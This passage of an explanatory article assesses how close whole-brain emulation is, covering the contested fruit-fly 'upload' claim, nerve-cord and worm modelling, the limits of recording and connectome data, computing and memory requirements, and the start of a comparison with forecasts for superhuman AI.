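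Critics thought these details undermined the headline. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argued that the brain model could have been replaced by a simple script that made the fly groom if there was dust, feed if there was sugar, and otherwise walk forward. The video would have looked much the same, because the body model already contained the skills that impressed viewers. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* made a similar argument about the environment, which was so simple that there may have been only one sensible thing to do at each moment. Even random output could look like fly behaviour once the body had smoothed it.

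Two weeks after the company's announcement, Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington used a worm to demonstrate the problem. The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* describes how they connected a simulation of the worm's wiring to a virtual fly body and trained an artificial neural network to translate the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs. The fly walked realistically. The worm's wiring cannot contain instructions for walking on six legs, so the trained network must have supplied them. Srinivas Turaga, who worked on the visual model that Eon had used, said that any random network attached to the body in this way might produce a walking fly.

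Andregg replied that he did not think of uploading as "a binary concept" and that it had different levels. Preserving Hope objected that on this view the 2024 model was already a partial upload before Eon added a body, and so was any model that uses brain wiring. Philip Shiu, who led the 2024 work and had become Eon's head of engineering, conceded to The Transmitter that the result was "not a full blown copy of a fly". He suggested calling it a digital twin or an embodied model.

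Andregg was right that success comes in degrees, and Sandberg and Bostrom also rank it in levels. But in their scheme an upload has to resemble one particular brain more than any other, and Eon did not claim to have tested this. Testing it would have been difficult because nobody recorded the mapped fly's neurons while she was alive.

It is easier to defend the claim that the brain model was some kind of emulation. The model follows a real connectome and runs at the timescale of spikes, and with the roughly 140,000 neurons that Eon reports, it would cover almost the whole brain. However, it gives every neuron the same properties apart from whether it excites or inhibits other neurons, so it hardly represents the diversity of cell types that Zanichelli and colleagues require even of a minimal emulation.

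The announcement also exaggerated the earlier evidence. Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload* reposted its claim that the 2024 model had predicted "motor behavior at 95% accuracy", but the published figure for all the tests is 91 percent. The 95 percent figure may come from the test with light, where the model was right about 101 of 106 types of neuron.

### Models with a nerve cord

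Eon's demonstration did not include a nerve cord or compare the real wiring with a scrambled version. Researchers have since done both, using the new male map and a similar map of a female's brain and nerve cord.

Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?*, simulated the leg circuits of two male flies, with about 10,000 neurons each. They compared each circuit with 30 rewired networks that kept progressively more of the real structure, and they set their criteria before seeing the results. Many of the rewired networks produced a rhythm at least as strong as the real one. But walking also requires opposing muscles to alternate, and both real circuits did this better than all of their rewired versions. On a scale where 1 is perfect alternation, the new male map scored 0.31 and its best rewired version 0.14, while the other male scored 0.17 and its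 best rewired version 0.08. Rhythmic leg activity alone is therefore weak evidence that a simulation's wiring is right.

When Guan and colleagues moved inputs between opposing groups of muscles, the groups stopped alternating, even though each motor neuron received almost as much excitation and inhibition as before. This result met every criterion in the new male map. In the other map, the effect was in the same direction but missed some criteria.

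In *The cyborg fly*, Muñoz Arias (2026) ran the complete male and female maps inside simulated bodies, using Shiu and colleagues' equations. Sugar made both flies extend the proboscis, and their leg joints resisted when something pushed them. A dark disc that grew as if approaching triggered a take-off signal in the male. But neither fly could stand up, coordinate its six legs or fly stably. For these tasks, Muñoz Arias had to add engineered controllers that the simulated brain could command.

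The results depended on how the neurons were modelled as well as on the wiring. When modelled as spiking networks, the leg circuits produced a rhythm in at most 5 percent of 4,320 runs. The same circuits produced rhythms when Muñoz Arias replaced the spikes with smoothly varying firing rates.

Muñoz Arias also rewired the maps in several ways to find out what feeding depends on. The response to sugar survived when neurons swapped partners with others of the same type. It disappeared when the rewiring ignored cell types, and almost disappeared when the rewiring shuffled only the synapse counts. A model could therefore pass the feeding test without reproducing the connections between individual neurons in a particular fly, so the test may be good evidence for a generic emulation but is poor evidence for an upload.

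Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, ran the female map without changing any of Shiu and colleagues' numbers. They tested 15 pathways whose roles experimenters already knew, using pass marks set in advance, and seven passed. Most signals got through when a pathway supplied at least about 2 percent of its target's input synapses. One pathway that failed runs from the neuron that triggers a fly's escape jump to the jump muscle's motor neuron. In the animal, that connection is partly an electrical synapse, which the map omits. Adding it by hand restored the signal.

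Minnick and colleagues then placed the model in a virtual body and let it search for odours behind walls. It reached 95 percent of 32 sources, while rewired versions reached 18 percent. The network had only a limited part in the search, so this is not quite the evidence that Eon's critics wanted. A hand-written rule determined which way to turn by comparing the odour on the left and right. The network supplied one number, the valence, which set how strongly the odour attracted or repelled the fly.

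In a smaller arena with three odour sources, Minnick and colleagues replaced the valence with a constant. A fly with its mushroom body disabled still found all three sources, and rewired flies found 2.55 on average. A constant and a hand-written rule had replaced the brain in this task, much as Preserving Hope said a script could. Muñoz Arias rebuilt a published odour-seeking model of this design and traced its success to the rule. Minnick and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that the connectome computes the turn.

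Minnick and colleagues' model can also learn to avoid an odour, because they added a rule that weakens certain synapses in the mushroom body when a punishment signal arrives. But with the wiring as mapped, the network learned to avoid the odour even when the punishment came without it. About 68 percent of the cells that encode smells responded to any given odour, compared with 5 to 10 percent in real flies, and most of them also fired when there was no odour. The model learned properly only after they reduced the strength of one class of synapses to 15 percent of its original value.

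*FPGAFly* (2026) describes running a map of 166,700 fly neurons on a single reprogrammable chip. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) used the fly's wiring as the structure of a controller that learned to move a simulated body. Such training can produce convincing movement, but it makes it harder to tell how much the original wiring contributed.

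### Why the worm is still unsolved

No one has faithfully emulated the worm *C. elegans*, although the map of its neural wiring dates from 1986. Most of its neurons signal through gradual changes in voltage instead of spikes, so the equations that work fairly well for flies don't suit them.

The worm's small size can also make it harder to model. Lappalainen and colleagues could describe 45,669 neurons with 734 numbers because the same types recur in hundreds of columns across the fly's eye. The worm's 302 neurons belong to more than 100 types, many with only one or two members. Researchers therefore have to work out the properties of nearly every neuron separately, and an error in any one matters more.

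The wiring is also an unreliable guide to how signals travel. When researchers measured how activity spread through living worms, it often differed from predictions based on the wiring map. Shiu and colleagues cite this as evidence that chemical signals outside the synapses matter.

BAAIWorm, a 2024 worm model, includes far more biological detail than the fly models. Its neurons have realistic shapes and several electrical compartments, and they control a soft body in a simulated three-dimensional environment. The virtual worm approaches an attractive source in zigzags, as living worms do. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) classes it as a model of a specific kind of behaviour, not a digital twin of the whole nervous system.

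Researchers have had a map of the worm's nervous system for forty years and still have not emulated it, which is a strong reason to doubt that scanning is the main obstacle to emulating people.

### How to tell whether a model is an emulation

Since a constant or a trained controller can produce lifelike movement, a decisive test must compare the model's inner workings with a living brain's. The Carboncopies Foundation suggests checking whether a digital fly has the same internal compass as a real one, in which a patch of activity moves around a ring of neurons as the fly turns and tracks its heading. It also suggests checking whether the model's behaviour changes with its internal state, as a real fly's does, and whether the model carries an individual's memories.

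In the strongest test, researchers would record and map the same animal, then check the model against held-back recordings. The model is a credible emulation if its prediction error is no larger than the difference between two recordings of that animal in the same conditions. This is a practical form of Sandberg and Bostrom's standard that the error should be smaller than the brain's own noise. The model should also do better than rewired versions with the same body and the same rules for connecting the brain to it.

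An upload has to meet one more condition:

E(A, A) < E(B, A)

for every other animal B of the same species. If a model of B predicts A's recordings just as well, then the model of A has captured only what the two animals have in common.

The *Fish Fire&Wire* zebrafish is a good candidate for the first part of this test, but testing for individuality would take at least two such fish.

A cruder test with flies may already be possible. Minnick and colleagues and Muñoz Arias both used the map of the female that favoured right turns in a maze, so researchers could check whether a model of her does the same. One match would be weak evidence, because a model that captured none of her individual habits would still have an even chance of preferring the correct side. With ten flies, such models would match all ten by luck only about once in a thousand attempts.

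## What a wiring map does not show

A wiring map shows which neurons connect and through how many synapses. The teams that modelled the fly had to assume or estimate nearly everything else, including how strongly each synapse acts and how each neuron responds. Google Research, which helped to make several of the largest maps, acknowledges that these maps "can only take us so far" without recordings of neurons at work. The maps also leave out most of the brain's chemistry and the rules by which it learns.

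### Recording a living brain

Ideally, researchers would record every spike of every neuron while an animal behaved normally. No experiment has yet recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the best recordings cover about half of the worm's neurons and about 80 percent of the larval zebrafish's brain.

The worm figure comes from animals that researchers held still. Schons reports that researchers can follow fewer than a third of a worm's neurons when it crawls freely. Its head swings by nearly twice its own width every second, and no software can keep track of the cells as the body bends.

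The zebrafish figure may be too high, because it is based on a brain of about 100,000 neurons. Janelia counts about 140,000 in its *Fish Fire&Wire* fish, and a recording of 80,000 neurons would cover 57 percent of that total.

These recordings are also slow. Most rely on calcium, and the microscope images each zebrafish neuron only about once a second, roughly a hundred times too slowly for the fastest cells. Using newer indicators that respond directly to a neuron's voltage, one team recorded 25,000 to 33,000 neurons more than 200 times a second, though only in a single fish. In August 2026 MIT engineers announced a high-speed microscope that images electrical activity across the zebrafish brain, according to WebWire's *High-speed microscopy reveals electrical activity across the brain*.

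The human brain is much further out of reach. Today's best optical methods can sample a million cells about 20 times a second, while a full human recording would have to sample 86 billion cells about 200 times a second:

- today: 10⁶ × 20 = 2 × 10⁷ measurements a second;
- needed: 8.6 × 10¹⁰ × 200 = 1.7 × 10¹³ measurements a second.

Sampling every neuron in a human brain 200 times a second would take about 860,000 times as many measurements per second as current methods can make. In the 1980s, electrodes sampled perhaps five cells at that rate, so recording capacity has grown about 20,000-fold in 40 years. If it kept growing at the same pace, closing the gap would take another 55 years. Growth will probably slow, because light cannot reach single cells deep inside a living brain and every added electrode damages tissue. Anyone who wants to emulate a person will therefore have to work out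 how most neurons behave without having recorded them.

### Many models fit one map

The map alone cannot settle how neurons behave, because different settings of a model can produce the same activity. Suppose that neuron A connects to neuron B through 100 synapses, and that B's firing rate follows a simple rule:

B's rate = k × 100 × (A's rate) − θ.

The map gives the number of synapses, 100, but not k, the strength of each synapse, or θ, the threshold that B's input must exceed. If A and B both fire 10 times a second, k = 0.02 with θ = 10 and k = 0.03 with θ = 20 both fit. But if A speeds up to 20 spikes a second, the first pair predicts that B will fire 30 times a second and the second predicts 40. A recording at the higher rate would show which is right. In a real brain, thousands of unknown numbers interact in this way.

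In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, a talk listed on the neuroscience seminar site World Wide, Beiran studied an artificial "student" network that learned to reproduce the activity of a "teacher" network with identical wiring but different neuron and synapse properties. The shared wiring was often not enough to make the student behave like the teacher. Recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons could remove the ambiguity, which is encouraging for large brains, where researchers can record only a small subset of neurons.

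Google, Janelia and Harvard have set up *ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025), a public test of how well models can predict the activity of a real brain. The team recorded 71,721 neurons in the *Fish Fire&Wire* zebrafish for two hours, imaging the whole brain every 0.914 seconds. The fish's head was fixed, but it could move its tail to swim in a virtual world. Each model receives the activity from either the last 4 or the last 256 images and must predict the next 32, about half a minute. Its score is the average difference between predicted and recorded activity.

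Most models did better than assuming that each neuron would continue at its recent average. A harder baseline was each neuron's average response to earlier showings of the same scene. For predictions half a minute ahead, only 53 of 120 runs of the models with short histories beat it. Models that predicted each neuron from its own past did about as well as models that could use the activity of other neurons. Since neurons do influence one another, the second kind of model had probably not learned these influences.

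Errors clustered in the pallium, a region that is probably involved in learning and memory and would therefore matter a great deal to an upload. Even a perfect model would make some errors, because synapses release their chemicals partly at random and the fish could smell and feel things that nobody recorded. Nobody knows how low the errors could go.

Another unsolved problem is combining data from several animals, which a generic emulation would require. *Forecasting Whole-Brain Neuronal Activity from Volumetric Video* (2025) describes a model that predicts the raw microscope video. Training it first on two other fish did not improve its predictions, though two fish are too few to rule out the approach.

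AI has since improved the scores. In *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025), a model with code written by an AI system beat all earlier methods except at predicting a single step ahead. But good predictions do not show that a model works as the brain does. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski, 2026) tested this on a simulated zebrafish whose true circuit was known. The circuit had 36 units and controlled how the fish turned and swam to follow moving patterns.

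Researchers had a language model write and revise hundreds of candidate programs, keeping those that best predicted the units' activity. The best program's error was almost ten times lower than that of established forecasting methods, but it failed on a pattern of motion that was not in its training data. Its internal connections were also wrong, with units depending on one another when they should have depended on signals from an earlier stage of the circuit.

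The researchers then repeated the search with a description of the circuit's organisation and a list of its connections, but not their strengths. The new winner handled the unseen motion far better, and it recovered which connections excite, which inhibit, and their relative strengths. Its error in the strength of those influences was more than 30 times smaller than the previous winner's. This is the best evidence so far that a map together with recordings of the same brain could reveal how a circuit works. However, the researchers had noise-free recordings of every unit and knew exactly what the fish saw, neither of which is available for a real zebrafish brain.

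When the researchers ran the fish's true circuit without the signals from its eyes, it predicted activity worse than a simple average did. Modellers of an isolated cubic millimetre of cortex have to invent much of its input, so a correct model could also predict poorly and be rejected.

Recordings can also mislead, because two neurons may fire together only because a third drives both. To find out which neurons affect which, researchers switch on one neuron with light and watch the rest. Zanichelli and colleagues report that Randi and colleagues (2023) tested 23,433 pairs of neurons in the worm's head this way and found that signals often do not match the wiring map.

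### Chemistry

An electron microscope shows the shape of a synapse but not which receptors it has. These proteins detect a signalling chemical and determine whether it excites or inhibits the receiving cell. Shiu and colleagues' fly model therefore depended on an assumption about how glutamate acts.

Neuromodulators such as serotonin and dopamine change how whole groups of neurons respond. Qi, Chai and Wen (2026), in *Serotonergic modulation of motor subspace dynamics drives a sleep-independent quiescent state*, found that serotonin can alter the joint activity of motor neurons and so bring on a state of stillness that is not sleep. The same wiring can therefore produce movement or rest, depending on the neuromodulators present.

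Even the worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, small protein fragments that neurons release as signals. Researchers have identified 461 pairings between neuropeptides and the receptors they activate. Some neuropeptides act within seconds and others over hours. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no worm simulation includes them. A map of the brain also leaves out hormonal signals from the rest of the body.

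Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, can also affect behaviour. Mu, Bennett and colleagues reported in *Cell* in 2019 that glia accumulate evidence that an action is futile and then suppress it. The *Fish Fire&Wire* recordings include this kind of passivity, and a model containing only neurons might keep swimming when the fish would stop.

Molecular labelling can fill some of these gaps. After expanding preserved tissue, researchers can stain it with antibodies that attach to chosen proteins, including particular receptors. Each round of imaging can show four to six kinds of protein, and repeated rounds have shown about 20. The labels can identify a cell's type and which chemicals it can detect. *A connectomic resource for neural cataloguing and circuit dissection* (2025) reports that researchers have already classed most synapses in the *Fish1* zebrafish map as excitatory, inhibitory or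 modulatory.

Schons warns that an accurate model might need hundreds of labels. At four to six labels a round, two hundred would take 33 to 50 rounds. Faster light microscopes might bring each round for a human brain down to 16,000 microscope-years, so all the rounds together would take roughly 530,000 to 800,000 microscope-years.

Labels on dead tissue also cannot show how much serotonin or dopamine was present from moment to moment, which researchers need sensors in living brains to measure. They have working sensors for six chemicals in zebrafish, including dopamine and noradrenaline, but the fish's brain also contains more than 100 neuropeptides.

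Some of this chemistry may be predictable from the genes that each neuron has switched on. Legorreta, Fleishman and Hesselink (2026), in *Whole-Brain Co-Mapping of Gene Expression and Neuronal Activity at Cellular Resolution*, recorded activity across the brains of behaving zebrafish, then expanded the tissue and measured gene expression in the same cells. Most neurons with matching gene expression also had more closely correlated activity. This was only a tendency, so a modeller could not work out what a particular neuron does from its gene expression alone.

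### Why a dead brain does not reveal how it learned

The brain changes on several timescales at once. A burst of spikes may strengthen or weaken a synapse for a few hundred milliseconds to several seconds. Longer-lasting changes in strength develop over minutes to hours, and synapses form and disappear over days to weeks. The slower changes involve more complicated molecular machinery, and researchers understand them less well.

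A scan records only the result of these changes. In one of the simplest proposed rules, a synapse strengthens when the neurons on both sides are active together:

new strength = old strength + η × (activity of A) × (activity of B).

A scan of a dead brain could at best show a synapse's new strength, not its old strength, the past activity or η, which sets how quickly the synapse learns. A strong synapse might have been strong since childhood or have strengthened an hour before death. To find the learning rule, researchers would have to observe the same synapse before and after it changes, which a destructive scan makes impossible.

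Nearly all modellers have left learning out. A model without learning might still recall an old memory stored in its synapses, but it could not form a new one.

Slightly wrong learning rules might cause subtler trouble. Benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, impair the formation of memories, lost sleep disrupts the process that makes memories last, and antidepressants can alter how people process emotions. If small chemical changes have such effects, an upload with inaccurate learning rules could begin as a recognisable person and then drift away from the original, much as someone might under the long-term influence of a drug.

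Researchers could try to measure the rules in cultured cells. They would grow a neuron of a known type from stem cells, which takes one to three months, stimulate it in a set way, then preserve it and examine its molecules. The examination kills the neuron, so each one would provide only one measurement. At $30 to $100 each, a million measurements would cost about $100 million. A hundred million would cost $5–10 billion, including some 6,000 microscopes, which could be more than the cost of the microscopes for scanning a human brain.

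Nobody knows how many measurements would be enough. For example, testing 100 types of neuron, each in 10 chemical states, with 100 patterns of input and 10 waiting times, would take a million measurements. With 1,000 types and 100 chemical states, it would take 100 million. The results might also be misleading, since neurons in a dish do not receive the same activity or chemicals as they would in a brain.

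Simulating the molecules of a synapse would avoid that problem, but with current methods each simulated measurement would cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a real one. At the top price of $100 per real measurement, a million simulated ones would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion. This might be a one-time cost, because people seem to differ mainly in their wiring. But their genes also alter the learning rules somewhat, so each upload might still need some measurements of its own.

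### Reasons for optimism

An emulation may not need every detail right in order to think. People who lose large amounts of brain tissue to injury or surgery can often still think and speak, which suggests that the rapid signalling between neurons tolerates a good deal of disruption. The comparison is limited because an injury leaves the remaining neurons working normally, while a mistaken equation in an emulation would affect every neuron at once.

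Researchers may also be able to predict how a neuron behaves from its shape, connections and molecules. Zanichelli and colleagues propose learning this relationship in small animals, where researchers can measure both the behavior and these features, then applying it to mammals. Researchers can scan a mammal's whole brain after death but cannot fully record its activity in life. Lappalainen and colleagues' fly model shows how much the wiring can contribute. Schons calls the approach speculative but surprisingly underexplored, and thinks studies costing tens of millions of dollars could show what data it would require in mammals.

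The approach will work only if the relationship holds across species. Ila Fiete, a neuroscientist at MIT, sees promise in the early models. But she points out in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine* that nobody yet knows exactly what most of the brain's circuits do.

### Experiments that could show how much detail is enough

Jeffrey Brown, a doctoral student at MIT, says in the same article that researchers don't agree on what "good enough" means. One way to find out is to build several models of one small animal, adding a single kind of detail each time, and check which additions improve predictions. Lappalainen and colleagues did a version of this for fly vision. When they gave their model only the connections between types of neuron, instead of between individual neurons, its predictions became poor.

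The worm would allow the most complete test, because researchers could stimulate each of its 300 neurons in turn and record the rest. Haspel and colleagues proposed this in 2023 and expected it to take thousands of hours of experiments. Up to 40 to 50 percent of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex, yet worms behave much alike. Researchers could test whether these differences matter by building models from several worms' maps. If the models also behaved alike, an emulation might not need to reproduce every connection.

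The images in *Fish Fire&Wire* include glia, so researchers could test how much glia matter by comparing how well models with and without them predict when the fish gives up swimming. Zebrafish larvae also learn to ignore a repeated startling stimulus, and the long-lasting form of this learning requires the fish to make new proteins. Unlike a model that cannot learn, one with the right learning rules should predict how the fish's activity changes during this learning.

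A larval zebrafish is less than a month old, so it cannot show whether an emulation would keep memories for decades. Older animals could help, but zebrafish lose their transparency as they grow. *Is a transparent fish the future of brain science* (Hamilton, 2026) reports that one leading brain research centre is shifting its work from fruit flies to *Danionella*, another tiny transparent fish.

Schons estimates that about $100 million would pay for recording and mapping the brains of several adult insects or young fish, and for studying learning, glia and neuromodulators. The *Fish Fire&Wire* fish alone has cost more than $10 million since 2019, though later animals should be much cheaper. If the tests showed that wiring and a few labels were enough, scanning would again be the main obstacle to emulating a human brain. If they showed that learning depends on hundreds of molecules, researchers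 could spend billions on a human scan and still be unable to run the emulation for more than a few minutes.

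## The computing power a human emulation would need

If researchers had a complete map of a human brain and knew how to set every number in the model, they would still need a computer to run it. A computer advances a brain model in small steps, usually of 0.1 milliseconds, so each second of the brain's life takes 10,000 steps. The power needed, in arithmetic operations per second (FLOP/s), is:

(neurons × operations per neuron per step + synapses × operations per synapse per step) × 10,000.

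A human brain has 86 billion neurons. The number of synapses is less certain, and Zanichelli and colleagues give a range of 100 to 1,000 trillion. A figure towards the low end, 170 trillion, is about 2,000 per neuron. Doubling the number of synapses would double the computation needed to simulate them.

### Counting the operations

The fly model of Shiu and colleagues uses one of the simplest kinds of neuron. Updating its two equations and checking for a spike takes about six operations per step. For a human brain that comes to

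86 billion × 6 × 10,000 ≈ 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

Synapses add little to the computation needed for the neurons. All the synapses on a neuron feed one shared variable, so the computer only has to do one addition each time a spike reaches a synapse. Human neurons at rest fire roughly 0.5 to 4 times a second. At one spike a second, the synapses need 1.7 × 10¹⁴ additions per simulated second, about 3 percent of what the neurons need.

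Zanichelli and colleagues also consider a more detailed model. Each neuron has five compartments with their own voltages and ion channels, the pores that let electric current through the membrane. Each synapse briefly weakens or strengthens with use. According to the data behind their report, a neuron then takes about 345 operations per step and a synapse about 8:

- neurons: 86 billion × 345 × 10,000 ≈ 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s;
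- synapses: 170 trillion × 8 × 10,000 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

The total rounds to the 10¹⁹ FLOP/s that people often give for a human emulation, and synapses account for 98 percent of it. This is far below the highest of Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 estimates, which ranged from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP/s depending on how much biological detail an emulation turns out to need.

Most of the computation for synapses is unnecessary. If a neuron fires once a second, its synapses transmit no spike in 9,999 steps out of 10,000. Between spikes, a synapse returns to rest along a known curve, so the computer can wait for the next spike and then calculate the synapse's state in about 100 operations. This cuts the synapses' share to 1.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. The neurons still need updating at every step, so the total falls to about 3.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, or 44 times less. Zanichelli and colleagues expect a saving of several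 orders of magnitude, which looks too optimistic for neurons this detailed. They also warn that the saving shrinks when many neurons fire at once, because keeping track of the spikes takes time.

### Why memory sets the number of chips

Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can do about 67 trillion ordinary operations a second. Its headline speed is around 15 times higher, but it reaches that only when multiplying large, regular grids of numbers, as AI models do, and brain wiring is too irregular for that. At the ordinary speed, reaching 3.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s would take about 4,800 chips.

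The chips also have to store each synapse's target neuron, strength and current state. At 16 bytes each, 170 trillion synapses fill 2.7 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so storing the synapses takes 34,000 chips, seven times as many as the arithmetic needs. Published estimates of 1 to 3 petabytes imply 12,500 to 37,500 chips. A model that learns needs about twice as many bytes per synapse, and would fit within 3 petabytes only if its builders stored some numbers less precisely or dropped the weakest synapses.

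Memory speed is also a limit. An H100 can move about 3 terabytes a second between its memory and its processors. The table shows how many chips it would take to run the five-compartment model at natural speed under each limit.

| Limit | Updating every synapse at every step | Updating synapses only when spikes arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 209,000 | 4,800 |
| Memory size | 34,000 | 34,000 |
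| Memory speed | 9 million | 3,600 at best |

The last figure holds only if the memory works at full speed. Successive spikes affect synapses stored in unrelated parts of the memory, and chips fetching scattered data reach perhaps 10 to 30 percent of full speed. That raises the figure to between 12,000 and 36,000 chips, about as many as are needed to hold the data in memory.

This result depends on the neurons being fairly simple. Zanichelli and colleagues report that two to five compartments per neuron are probably enough in many situations, but that highly detailed models could need hundreds. With 500 compartments per neuron, the neurons alone would need about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, or 450,000 chips, and arithmetic would again be the main limit.

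### Why more chips do not buy much speed

To run at natural speed, the computer must finish each 100-microsecond step of the simulation within 100 microseconds. If 20,000 chips share the brain, each holds 4.3 million neurons, and updating them takes about 11 microseconds even with less precise arithmetic that doubles the chip's speed. At five times natural speed, each step can take only 20 microseconds, which leaves 9 for delivering spikes and exchanging them with other chips. At ten times natural speed, the 10 microseconds allowed would be too short even to update the neurons. An emulation of this kind could therefore reach at most about five times natural speed.

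Adding chips gives each one fewer neurons to update, but it does not make signals travel faster between them. In an emulation running at 100 times natural speed, each step would last one microsecond. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu et al., 2026) reports that a message takes 1.07 microseconds to make a single hop through the network of LineShine, a new supercomputer in Shenzhen. Adding chips also spreads each neuron's targets across more of them, so each spike has to reach more chips.

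Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, ran into this problem with a much smaller network. They simulated 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses, about as many as lie under a square millimetre of cortex, on chips that place memory right beside each processor. Four chips ran the network 22.7 times faster than real time, a record for this standard test, but eight chips reached at most 15.6 times. Updating the neurons was the smallest part of the work, so spreading them across more chips saved little. A human emulation may not be able to run as fast, since holding a human brain's synapses at the same density would take over two million of these chips.

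The limit of five is an estimate for one design and could change. Spikes take time to travel along axons, so a simulator can send them early while the chips do other work. In Feng and colleagues' model of a human brain, the average delay was about 76 steps. Software that used these delays and sent spikes only where they were needed ran 59 to 262 percent faster than the standard method. However, some connections have a delay of only one step, so the chips that hold them must still stay closely synchronized.

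Adding computers helps while a simulation is still slow. Feng and colleagues' whole-brain model ran nearly four times faster on four times as many computers, an efficiency of 94 percent. Their model of half a brain, which gave each computer less work, fell to 71 percent efficiency on eight times as many computers because communication between them began to delay the calculations.

### The largest runs so far

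Fudan University's model of 86 billion neurons, which ran on 14,012 GPUs, shows how little arithmetic speed can matter. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) gives the cluster's theoretical peak as 126 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, about 24 times what a model with the simplest neurons would need to run at natural speed. The Fudan neurons were somewhat more complicated, but the model's time steps were ten times longer, which reduces the computation required.

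In *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (preprint 2022, final version 2024), Lu, Du and colleagues report that their simulation took 65 seconds to reproduce one second of brain activity when neurons fired about 7 times a second, and 119 seconds when they fired 30 times a second. The often-quoted speed of 1/120 of real time is therefore the slowest case, and a resting brain would run at closer to 1/65. They attribute the slowness to memory access and spike communication.

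Limited memory also forced Lu and colleagues to simplify the model. The GPUs had 224 terabytes in total, less than 5 bytes for each of the model's 47.8 trillion synapses. They gave neurons in the cortex about 1,000 synapses each and those in the cerebellum only 100, for an average near 600. They left out learning and the delays between neurons. Because of the long time steps, the neurons' voltages were off by about 5 percent after one second of simulated time, and the error grew in longer runs.

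The model's activity resembled brain scans of the person whose MRI supplied the guessed wiring, with a correlation of 0.93 at rest. But Lu and colleagues had adjusted the model to match those scans, and each point in a scan averages over a great many neurons.

In 2026, Feng and colleagues ran a larger model on LineShine, with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 computers. It sustained 24 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, about 1 percent of those computers' peak. To save memory, their software can recreate synapses from a random-number formula each time it needs them instead of storing them. In a test on a small part of the brain, this and a more compact index reduced memory use to 22 percent. Recreating synapses this way works only because the wiring is random, drawn from statistics based on MRI scans, whereas an emulation would have to store the real connections.

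A 2025 simulation on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer modelled far fewer neurons, but in much more detail. *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (University of Electro-Communications, 2025) describes a whole mouse cortex with almost 10 million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 regions. The model represented each neuron as a branching structure of many compartments. Its wiring came from the Allen Institute's databases, not from a synapse-by-synapse map.

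The run used 145,728 of Fugaku's 158,976 computers. Feng and colleagues estimate its speed at 7.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, about 2 percent of what those computers can do. Simulating one second of brain activity took about 32 seconds, according to *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025), a personal blog post. Anton Arkhipov, who led the Allen Institute's side of the work, said the simulation showed that much larger models are achievable. A human brain has over 6,000 times as many synapses as this model, so simulating one at the same level of detail would take thousands of Fugakus, even at 32 times slower than real time.

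### Whether hardware is the obstacle

Machines that could hold a simple human emulation already exist. El Capitan, an American supercomputer, has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory. xAI's Colossus AI cluster began with 100,000 H100 chips, enough for between two and eight emulations. Based on a forecast by the AI Futures Project, the world's stock of AI chips would be equivalent to 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. If each emulation needed 20,000 H100s, the whole stock could run 2,000 emulations, and 1 percent of it could run 20.

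A network about the size of the human cortex, with 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, should also fit on the European supercomputer JUPITER, according to *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025). The paper bases this on runs with up to 1,024 GPUs and on building small pieces of larger networks.

The failure to emulate even a worm is strong evidence that hardware is not the main obstacle. Schons points out that a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple digital neurons, several times as many as a worm has, and concludes that the central problem is getting the data to set each neuron's parameters. Hardware could still become the main obstacle if faithful emulation requires molecular detail.

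Finding those numbers would also take computing power, because researchers would have to run the model many times and adjust it after each run. Zanichelli and colleagues found too little evidence to estimate how much. A human model that ran 65 times slower than real time would take more than two months to simulate one day, so tuning its learning rules could take far longer than building it.

Even a finished emulation would be expensive to run. At a cloud price of about $2 an hour for each H100, 20,000 chips would cost $40,000 an hour, and the range of 12,500 to 37,500 chips gives $25,000 to $75,000. If the same 20,000 chips ran the emulation at five times natural speed, each hour of the emulation's own time would cost $8,000, compared with about $200 for an hour of a senior professional's time.

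AI models are cheaper still. A leading model needs perhaps 8 to 16 chips for each running copy, so the chips for one emulation could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies. An AI model writes a 2,000-word memo in about 3,000 tokens (the word fragments that companies charge for), which costs 3 to 9 cents at $10 to $30 per million tokens. An emulated person who took three hours to write it at natural speed would cost $120,000 to run.

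Better chips will narrow these gaps only slowly, because an emulation depends mostly on the speed of memory and of the links between chips. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the peak arithmetic speed of hardware has tripled every two years, while memory speed has grown 1.6-fold and link speed 1.4-fold. Over a decade, those rates come to about 240-fold for arithmetic, tenfold for memory and fivefold for the links.

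## Forecasts for emulation and for superhuman AI

Forecasters' dates for human brain emulation range from the late 2040s to the twenty-second century. As of late 2026, most prominent forecasts for superhuman AI fall between 2027 and 2040. Emulation would come first only if AI took far longer than most forecasters now expect. Illustrative probabilities based on these dates give that about a 6 percent chance.

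### When a human emulation might arrive

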